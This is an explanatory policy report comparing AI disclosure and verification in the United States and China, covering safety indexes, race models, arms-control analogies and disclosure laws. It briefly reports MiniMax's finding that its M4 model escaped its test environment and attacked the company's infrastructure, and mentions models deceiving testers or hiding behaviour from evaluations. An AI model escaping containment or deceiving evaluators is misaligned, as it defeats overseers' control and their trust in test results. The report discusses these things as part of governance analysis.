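# International transparency and verification of AI development between open and secretive countries

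## What the United States and China reveal about AI development

The United States and China are the main case in international AI transparency and verification because their companies make most of the world's strongest AI models. Companies in both countries publish some facts about their work, share others only with their own government, and keep the rest private, but they withhold different things. A Chinese company may give away a finished model and publish almost nothing about its safety tests, while an American company may describe its tests at length but keep the model on its own computers. Each side can therefore point to something the other hides, and each may fear that its own openness helps a rival that shares less in return.

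### Models, chips and data centres

A frontier developer is a company or state body that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems.

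Each AI model these companies produce is a file of billions or trillions of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, software feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Engineers call the computing power needed for training and running models "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Because chips differ in power, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100.

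Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company's paper on competition with China, ranks access to chips as the most important ingredient of AI development. American companies develop the most capable chips, and the US government limits China's supply of them. R. David Edelman, a former cyber diplomat in the Obama administration, said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that people now size the data centres that house AI chips by electric power (50 megawatts, 100 megawatts, a gigawatt) rather than by number of chips.

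An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, users send their questions to the developer's servers and get answers back. Edelman compares using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. As Edelman partly concedes, this slightly overstates what open weights reveal, because a developer can publish them and still withhold the training data and the training process. People who download the weights can use and alter the model without having a full account of how it was made.

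### How far apart the best models are

Estimates in late 2026 put the best Chinese models roughly three to nine months behind the best American ones. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used general benchmark scores to estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking ability. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

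These figures are close to the longer-term record. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited to a House committee an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of *Red Lines* with commentary from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives that report's range as three to twelve months. All such figures compare models that outsiders can use and leave out whatever developers in either country are running privately, so they measure the gap between the two countries' laboratories only indirectly.

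### Disclosure, transparency and verification

Suppose a company says it has tested a new model for bioweapon risk, meaning whether the model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen. That statement is disclosure, which is information a developer or state gives about itself, but it reveals little because outsiders cannot judge how hard the test was. If the company then publishes the questions, scoring method and results, it becomes more transparent. Outsiders can learn more about what it is doing and criticise the method, although they still have to trust that the company reported its results accurately.

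Now suppose the company lets an outside laboratory repeat the tests on the same model, and the laboratory gets the same scores. This is verification, in which one party checks whether another's statements are true or its commitments are kept. The laboratory has confirmed the declaration's correctness but not its completeness, which is whether the company declared everything it should have. The company could be running a second, more dangerous model in the next building, and the repeated tests would give the same scores.

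Transparency can also increase without the developer disclosing anything. Open weights are the best example, because a foreign government can download a model and test it without asking. According to a CNAS commentary (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, has released five reports on Chinese models since January 2025. A Chinese institute testing a leading American model would have to use the developer's servers, on terms that the developer sets and can withdraw.

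But having a model's weights does not settle every question about it. In a joint report of 20 November on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that their behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee has a political case to make, but the technical concern does not depend on it, because tests cover only a sample of a model's behaviour, and a model that behaves well on that sample could still behave badly elsewhere.

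### What each country keeps back

Countries can keep at least seven aspects of AI secret: weights, training methods, safety tests, incidents, unreleased models, total computing capacity, and military or state programmes. A country can be open about some of these and secretive about others.

China is plainly more open than the United States with model weights. The strongest American models stay closed, while Chinese developers turned to open-weight models after 2022, when American chip controls and the launch of ChatGPT hit them within two months of each other, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. China's openness also has political backing. In *Kimi and Xi*, commentators at the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk read a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as a firm endorsement of keeping AI open.

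This may not last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, argued in October that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Some Chinese developers have since moved partway in that direction. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported in the state-run Global Times in December that MiniMax, DeepSeek and others had moved to tiered disclosure. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the general release of its new M4 model and said it would offer them separately to a limited set of compliant domestic research institutions. American testers can therefore no longer assume that the downloadable version of a Chinese model includes all of its capabilities.

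Chinese laboratories also publish a good deal about training methods. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told a House committee in April 2026 that they had shown genuine innovations in research papers and technical reports, and that American researchers acknowledge these innovations. But the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan accepts that distillation campaigns are serious but maintains that they improve a model only to a limited extent. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle, because a technical report can describe an architecture in full and leave out where the training data came from. American companies do not disclose the data sets behind their closed models.

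Published safety tests show the opposite pattern. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%. In nine cases the result was available at or before launch. For 813 releases they found no safety disclosure of any kind. The companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The count, which averages about 95 models per company, also gives minor models the same weight as flagships. If companies document their flagships better, it understates disclosure for the models that matter most. Because it covers only Chinese firms, it can't show how much more or less American firms disclose.

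DeepSeek shows how the two kinds of openness come apart. Anyone can download its models. Yet as of the summer of 2026 it had no published safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. That changed on 3 December, when the company put a summary of its risk policy online. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes four areas of concern (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and three tiers:

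- L1 covers models weaker, in the relevant area, than the strongest existing open-weight models. DeepSeek may release their weights once they pass the applicable safety assessment.
- L2 covers models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight models but fall short of the best closed ones. These need further analysis, mitigation and the approval of a new ethics committee.
- L3 covers models that match or exceed the best closed ones. The committee may approve release only if the assessment finds a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines, and staff must first write traceable internal records.

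Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will turn off its web service's filters when it tests any model it plans to open, because those filters are not released with the weights. Publishing this policy is a real advance in disclosure, but it discloses only a procedure. The records that would show whether DeepSeek followed the procedure are internal, and the committee is made up of company staff, with outside experts joining only by invitation.

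The most quoted comparison between the two countries concerns incidents. American Security Project's *The AI Threat Transparency Gap* reviewed thirty AI companies in the United States and China and found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks involving their products, services or consumers. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists an American example of this kind of publication, a March 2025 report by Anthropic on real attempts to misuse its Claude models, which describes how the company caught them and what action it took.

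The review deserves some caution because it covered only thirty firms. If the two countries had equal shares, 60% would mean nine American companies, but the summary of the findings gives neither the split nor how the reviewers chose the firms. A sample that favoured large American laboratories and small Chinese application companies would have produced a gap by itself. The sponsor also has a standpoint. American Security Project published the review, *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), in December 2025 under the AI Imperative 2030 programme, which exists to argue that the "open world", led by the United States, must win the AI race. None of this makes the result wrong, and the SemiAnalysis count points the same way. But the reviewers measured only voluntary publication, not whether companies detect threats or report them to regulators.

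The zero may also be out of date. Ma reports that MiniMax disclosed alarming findings about M4, in about as much detail as American companies give in their warnings. MiniMax said that in testing, the model broke modern cryptographic schemes that had no publicly reported breaks, and chained software flaws together to escape its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure.

Outsiders know little about unreleased models in either country. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes how American laboratories hold future products still under test and specialised models that help with AI research. These models may be more capable than anything on sale, which makes them attractive targets for theft and gives their owners a legitimate reason to say little about them.

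Anthropic's approach to disclosure is the opposite of DeepSeek's. It publishes specifications for how its models should behave and the system prompts, or standing instructions, that they run on. In 2026 it described how its Mythos system could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and in June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. Outsiders cannot download the weights of Mythos or Fable 5, and they know about the next generation only from what the company chooses to announce. Liu reports that Anthropic postponed that generation's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 on safety grounds. Outsiders cannot tell from that announcement how strong the model will be or what else the company is training.

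Total computing capacity is easier to see in the United States, if only because companies there announce their data centres and have to raise money for them. But Edelman notes that developers have announced far more projects than are on the way to completion, and the announcements do not show how a company divides its chips between training and serving customers. Chinese capacity is harder to see, partly because of American restrictions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that it includes more than 1.5 gigawatts of chips that those restrictions forbid, and owners of smuggled chips will not disclose how many they have.

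Military and state programmes are the most closed in both countries. Public information about Chinese military use comes largely from American accusers. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, and cites an analysis linking DeepSeek to the modernisation of the Chinese army's medical services. The House Homeland Security Committee devotes an annex to Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations of military ties. The large American companies have dropped their earlier bans on military work, but openness about contracts does not extend to operations. When reporters pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the American campaign against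 Iran, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, so a foreign government could not find out from the company's publications.

### Grading the companies

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fullest recent comparison of companies in both countries. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the results from A+ to F. The grades for three measures, and the companies that answered the survey, were as follows.

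| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D | No |
| xAI | US | F | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | No |
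| Mistral | France | F | F | D- | No |

Three American companies stand well above the rest on information sharing, but American companies in general are not as open. Among the other companies, nationality explains much less. xAI gets the same D as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, Meta is only a step higher, and Mistral, which is subject to the European Union's AI law, ties with DeepSeek at the bottom.

The grades also put Chinese companies at a disadvantage, as the institute has acknowledged. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) cautioned that its scores reward self-governance and public disclosure, which are much less valued in Chinese business, and that China already regulates advanced AI. For the 2026 edition, the institute briefed the graders on Chinese rules. Yet half of the ten information-sharing indicators still record whether a company joined voluntary schemes or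 signed statements, including the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice and the institute's own survey. Chinese companies have less reason than American ones to take part in most of these.

The institute cannot verify what any company in the table reports, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also admits that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that describes its practices poorly. The index therefore measures what companies disclose, and a high grade is only weak evidence that a company acts well.

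### What only the home government hears

The Chinese government may know a fair amount about models on which companies have published nothing. Chinese companies have legal duties to their regulators, and they also register for safety assessments by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. CAICT opened its first round of assessments for 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. How much the government knows is unclear, and a public count such as SemiAnalysis's cannot measure it.

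American companies also tell their government things they do not tell the public, often voluntarily. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, if a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses unmitigated material risk, the company "aims to share information with appropriate government authorities". This is only an aim, and the company decides when the condition has been met. CNAS (2025) judged that voluntary sharing between laboratories and the federal government already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as the costs of transparency rose. It argued that a handful of companies hold the expertise while the government tries to catch up.

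Private reporting by AI companies to their own governments is close to worthless to a rival state. Neither a report that DeepSeek files in Beijing nor a confidential briefing from OpenAI to American officials does anything to reassure the other country's government. Such reporting may even add to suspicion, since each government knows that the other has seen something that it has not. Governments also withhold their own findings. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee's report on Chinese models has a classified annex.

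### How each side sees the other's secrecy

American suspicion of Chinese AI starts with the state. *Red Lines* argues that the Communist Party erases the boundaries between government, army and private business, so a company's public statements reveal little about what the state can do with its models. Others worry about models China has not released. Alex Stamos, formerly head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that it is "quite possible" the Chinese have very good models in private, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He was guessing, but nothing in the public record rules it out. A Chinese analyst could say the same of American laboratories with better evidence, since those laboratories admit to holding models back.

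Chinese critics of American secrecy focus more on American motives than on closed models. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the Communist Party newspaper's site People's Daily Online, draws on a report in the American magazine Wired to say that the group Build American AI ran an undisclosed influence campaign to promote AI and stoke fear of China. The group has links to a political fund whose backers include the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. On this account, Americans conceal who pays for the warnings about Chinese secrecy. State media have an obvious interest in the story, although the original reporting is American. The commentary on Huxiu also complains that Washington uses the software and services the world depends on as weapons, and says that cheap, open Chinese models threaten this power. In this view, a closed American model is a means of control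 because its owner can cut off a foreign user at any time.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more worried that, as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, a government may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack and may assume it was an attack (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). In the same collection, Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, doubts that the two countries can soon be open with each other about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities, where verification is hard and trust is low. Sun would start with less sensitive matters, such as shared methods for assessing risk.

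## Whether to disclose when a rival does not, and how much proof is enough

A country that tells the world more about its AI than its rival does may be giving help away for nothing. The argument for keeping quiet has three premises:

1. What the country discloses helps its rival.
2. The rival will disclose nothing comparable in return.
3. The loss from helping the rival outweighs any gain in safety.

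If all three are true, the country should wait for its rival to disclose first. But the rival can reason the same way, and then neither discloses, even if both would prefer an exchange.

### What a rival can use

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because a developer cannot take them back once a rival has downloaded them. Security details, such as how a laboratory guards its servers or which software flaws it has yet to fix, are also best kept private, because few people other than thieves need them.

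Whether to disclose training methods is less clear-cut. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, described access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If that is right, methods that save computing power help a country short of chips the most, and publishing them partly undoes American export controls. By contrast, if an American company reports a safety result, such as that its new model gave useful answers to 3% of a set of questions about making pathogens, a Chinese laboratory cannot use that number to train a better model.

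Safety information can still help a rival. An incident report that includes a working attack lets readers repeat it, so a developer may leave out the details or wait until it has fixed the flaw. It is harder to give a warning without revealing that a capability is within reach. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that even a proof of concept can intensify competition. When MiniMax disclosed that its M4 model had broken modern cryptographic schemes, every other laboratory learned that a model could do this, but MiniMax could not have given a useful warning without revealing it.

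People can also lose access to a model without losing access to information about it. In June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. That same month, the company published a report, which foreigners could still read, on its progress towards AI that builds better AI.

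### What disclosure achieves without reciprocity

Chinese developers publish weights that the leading American laboratories keep back, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have recently said more about risk than they used to, so the claim that a rival will disclose nothing in return is too strong for the United States and China. These companies may not have been responding to American disclosure, though, because companies have their own reasons to publish. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several for firms in research races. A firm may want to signal its strength and commitment, push cautious competitors out of the race, or establish "prior art" that stops others from patenting an idea. In the paper's own model, where firms can keep a partial success secret, knowledge spills over to a competitor only if a firm solves the first stage soon after the race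 begins. Companies that publish freely today may therefore stop as the race nears its end.

Much of the benefit of disclosure does not depend on whether a rival discloses too. If an American laboratory reports that a model deceived its testers, other American laboratories can look for the same fault and regulators can ask about it. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that binding rules like those for aircraft should now follow. Anthropic also takes a hard line on China. Chhabra told the Senate that the company had barred businesses majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models anywhere in the world, and Anthropic argues in *2028* that America's task is largely to avoid making it easier for the Communist Party to catch up. These positions suit Anthropic commercially, but they are consistent, because a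 country can require its developers to publish safety results while denying a rival chips and models.

A country that publishes safety findings may also benefit when a rival uses them, since a serious accident could harm both. This benefit is less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that states may respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it, which can offset the gain.

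The argument for silence therefore works for weights and security details and has some force for methods that save computing power. It is weak for most safety results and incident reports. It does not settle whether a country should reveal how capable its AI is, because that depends on how a rival would react to learning how close the race is.

### When rivals know how close they are

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI wins and works safely, 1 − *e* if a competitor's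 does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team regards a competitor's success as no better than disaster.

The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. With two teams, the equilibrium safety levels (none can exceed 1) are:

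- µ/2*e* if neither team knows any capability, including its own.
- *x*/(1 + *e*) if each team knows only its own capability, *x*.
- Δ/*e* for the leading team if both know both capabilities and the gap between them is Δ.

The paper's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither capability known | Each knows its own | Both known to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
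| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability, but companies can measure their own models, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety the most, but a weak team wins only if its competitor is also weak. When both capabilities are public, any two closely matched teams cut safety, however strong they are. This makes public knowledge more dangerous in the top row. Public knowledge is safer in the bottom row, where enmity is low and cutting safety counts for more than capability, so even this model does not always favour secrecy.

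Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of this set-up, with two states as the racers, but added luck, so the state with the better performance is more likely to win but not certain to. If the states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. With *m* = 5, a lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning. With *m* = 50 it gives 99%, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one, in which the better performer always wins.

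This change can reverse the result. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When luck matters, a state gains little by cutting safety, so two states that know they are close have less reason to cut it. A state that knows it is far behind can also give up, whereas if capabilities are secret it may keep taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too.

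Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles rapidly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. They illustrate the danger of disclosure with the launch of Sputnik, a public demonstration by a closely matched rival that made the United States speed up its own satellite programme.

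These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and did not test it against a full set of races. The missile case also shows why a country that is behind may refuse to disclose. Honest figures might have calmed the Americans but would have exposed how weak the Soviet Union was.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against hype about rapid progress, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away, but progress since then has made that a poor reason to assume that small leads don't matter. If the race is decisive, public knowledge of capabilities does the most harm when rivals are close, and American and Chinese AI systems are only months apart. This is a reason to be careful about announcing capabilities, but not to withhold safety results, because "information" in both models means knowledge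 of how capable each side is. Neither model includes states choosing what to disclose, or the two sides making an agreement and checking it.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Agreements raise a different problem, which Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the transparency–security trade-off. Inspectors who verify that a country is complying may also learn things that would help its rival win a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is why two rivals rarely agree not to race, even though they could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply that way. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain it, because a country could let inspectors in to prove that it was complying.

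In a model of arms control, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Any deal needs monitoring good enough that the first state expects to be caught if it arms. The monitoring must also reveal so little else that the second state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow, the two sides cannot make a deal, even though both would gain from one.

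Iraq is their most striking case. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors had to establish that Iraq had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspections, and American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

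Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspections mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

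Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence that Saddam feared exposure, but the claim about the war is much less certain. A government that wanted him gone might have found other grounds for invading, and Iraq also had reason to doubt that full compliance would ever end sanctions.

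Inspectors can expose weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop believing its promises of protection if the shortages became known. An AI developer or its government could have similar worries. Inspectors sent to count chips might learn that a country has far fewer than its rivals believe, or that it smuggled many of them in.

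Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted item is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for a civilian one, and when it sits next to other secrets. AI has most of these features. The same data centre can train a new model, serve ordinary customers and process military data, and a model's weights fit on a few hard drives. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call the trade-off the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, within political limits, but could not yet verify rules on the computations inside data centres. They think five years of serious effort would make that possible, largely through technical methods that reveal less to the inspector.

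### How likely detection must be

An agreement can survive some undetected cheating as long as cheating is a bad bet. Suppose a country that complies gets a payoff of *c*. If it cheats and nobody notices it gets *g*, and if its rival catches it, it loses *L*. When the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* on average. Complying is at least as good if

*p* ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*g* + *L*).

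With *c* = 4, *g* = 10 and *L* = 8, the required probability of detection is 6/18, or one third. Inspectors could miss two out of three violations and still deter a country that weighed its chances this way.

If successful cheating brings a decisive lead, so that *g* is 100 instead of 10, the required probability rises to 96/108, or about 0.89. The two sides would have to raise the penalty from 8 to 188 to bring it back to one third by punishment alone. But a decisive lead may also protect the cheat from punishment. If *L* falls to zero, the required probability is 0.96.

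Inspection also reduces a country's payoff by *s*, through expense, disruption and exposed secrets. If this reduction is the same whether or not the country cheats, it cancels out of the comparison and the required detection probability stays the same. But it does affect whether the country joins. A country that would get *n* without a deal joins only if *c* − *s* is at least *n*. With *c* = 4 and *n* = 2, it will accept an *s* of up to 2.

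Under the transparency–security trade-off, more intrusive inspection usually raises both the chance of detection, *p*, and the inspected country's loss, *s*. Suppose for illustration that *s* = 3*p*. The country will then accept a detection probability of up to two thirds. That is enough when *g* is 10, since anything above one third deters cheating. When *g* is 100, inspectors need a detection probability of 0.89. The country would then lose about 2.67 and be left with 1.33, less than the 2 it gets without a deal, so no level of inspection is both acceptable to the country and enough to deter cheating.

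Coe and Vaynman derive a similar condition, but in their model a secret effort to arm can fail, and a state that succeeds reveals its new weapons at once to gain bargaining power. Expecting such disclosure may be too optimistic for AI. A country that had secretly built a model good at hacking would have strong reasons to hide it, so inspectors could not rely on the country to reveal its own violation.

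The inequality leaves out false alarms. If a rival mistakes a burst of ordinary commercial computing for a forbidden training run, it may punish a country that has complied, which reduces the value of complying. The inequality also assumes that a potential cheat knows the chance of detection. Deterrence depends on the chance the cheat believes it faces, so a monitoring system that works well in secret may not deter anyone.

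### Catching a violation in time

Arms-control negotiators call the usual standard of proof "adequate" or "effective" verification. Under this standard, a country must be able to detect a significant violation early enough to respond and deny the violator the benefit, but it need not catch every violation. Whether verification meets this standard depends on how large a violation has to be before it matters, how soon the other side would notice, and how long it would need to respond.

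Battleships in the 1920s and 1930s met this standard without any inspections. Spies could miss small breaches of the tonnage limits, but the British Admiralty was confident that "large excess would be readily detected". Because a large warship took years to build, rivals had time to respond. Coe and Vaynman point out that the level of a limit matters for the same reason. An agreement that allows a country a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because one hidden bomb adds little to a hundred but matters a great deal when there should be none.

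If a lead in AI could be decisive, the standard would be much harder to meet. The violation that mattered could be a single training run, and the violator might need only months to turn it into an advantage its rival could not reverse. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses how long progress can stay hidden before restraint breaks down. In its model, two firms can develop AI at full speed or hold back to the pace of safety research. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay.

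Firms race when the risk of disaster is low, even if cheating would be detected quickly. When the risk is high enough, they can restrain themselves however long detection takes, because each fears the disaster. Transparency matters at levels of risk in between, where restraint lasts only if the delay in detection is below a certain limit. A firm that breaks away gains a lead equal to that delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed pace. If the agreed pace is half of full speed and hidden work stays hidden for six months, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress, which equals the lowest current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models.

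Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, although they built the model for profit-seeking firms. A government would gain from such evaluators only if it believed what they reported about its rival's companies.

A deal is possible in principle even when the temptation to cheat is high. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring could be perfect and reveal nothing else, the two sides would make a deal however decisive the weapon was. The monitoring side would see any cheating at once and respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying. A deal is ruled out when monitoring that is close to perfect would reveal too much else.

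### Whether a pact needs trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can restrain AI without trusting each other. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and would aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that each country is better off complying. The two countries would agree in advance on warning signs and on which steps each would slow or pause when those signs appeared, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing power.

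This view has some historical support. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, finds that arms control has been possible both in tense periods and in better ones. Rivals can also offer each other rewards. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both comply because each would lose by breaking the deal. When technological leadership is very valuable, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

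Wagman's plan still needs a lot of transparency. A foreign government may be able to notice a large new data centre, but it can't see from outside how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. The most important warning signs may be the ones each country is least willing to let the other inspect.

Part of the case that a pact does need trust comes from Fudenberg and Koh's (2026) *Racing to Ruin*, a model in which each of two firms suspects the other of being a type that will never stop, whatever the danger. If the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can make things worse at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to go first, but detection helps once it is fast enough. The result depends on the assumption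 that stopping is permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where firms can pause and restart, restraint is easier to keep up because a firm that slows down can speed up again if the other cheats.

Wagman is right that the two governments do not need to like each other or share values. *Racing to Ruin* uses "trust" to mean only the belief that a rival responds to incentives. A pact based on detection and penalties also depends on that belief, since penalties do not deter a government that would race regardless. Each government must also expect the other to deliver the promised benefits and not to use inspections for espionage. A neutral inspectorate could ease fears of espionage, but only if both governments believed it was neutral. Iraq had good reason to doubt the neutrality of the inspectors sent there in the 1990s.

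## How disclosure laws reach developers in other countries

A government can sometimes learn about a rival's AI without an agreement. It can require every company that sells in its market to disclose information about its AI, and fine or exclude those that refuse. The European Union, China and three American states have passed disclosure laws, and members of Congress have proposed a national one. Such laws work only where the government has leverage over the developer, such as customers, offices or assets on its territory.

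### American state laws

The state laws are patterned on the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer above this compute threshold must publish a short report with each new model, giving its intended uses and any restrictions.

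"Large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Their report on each model must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

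Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

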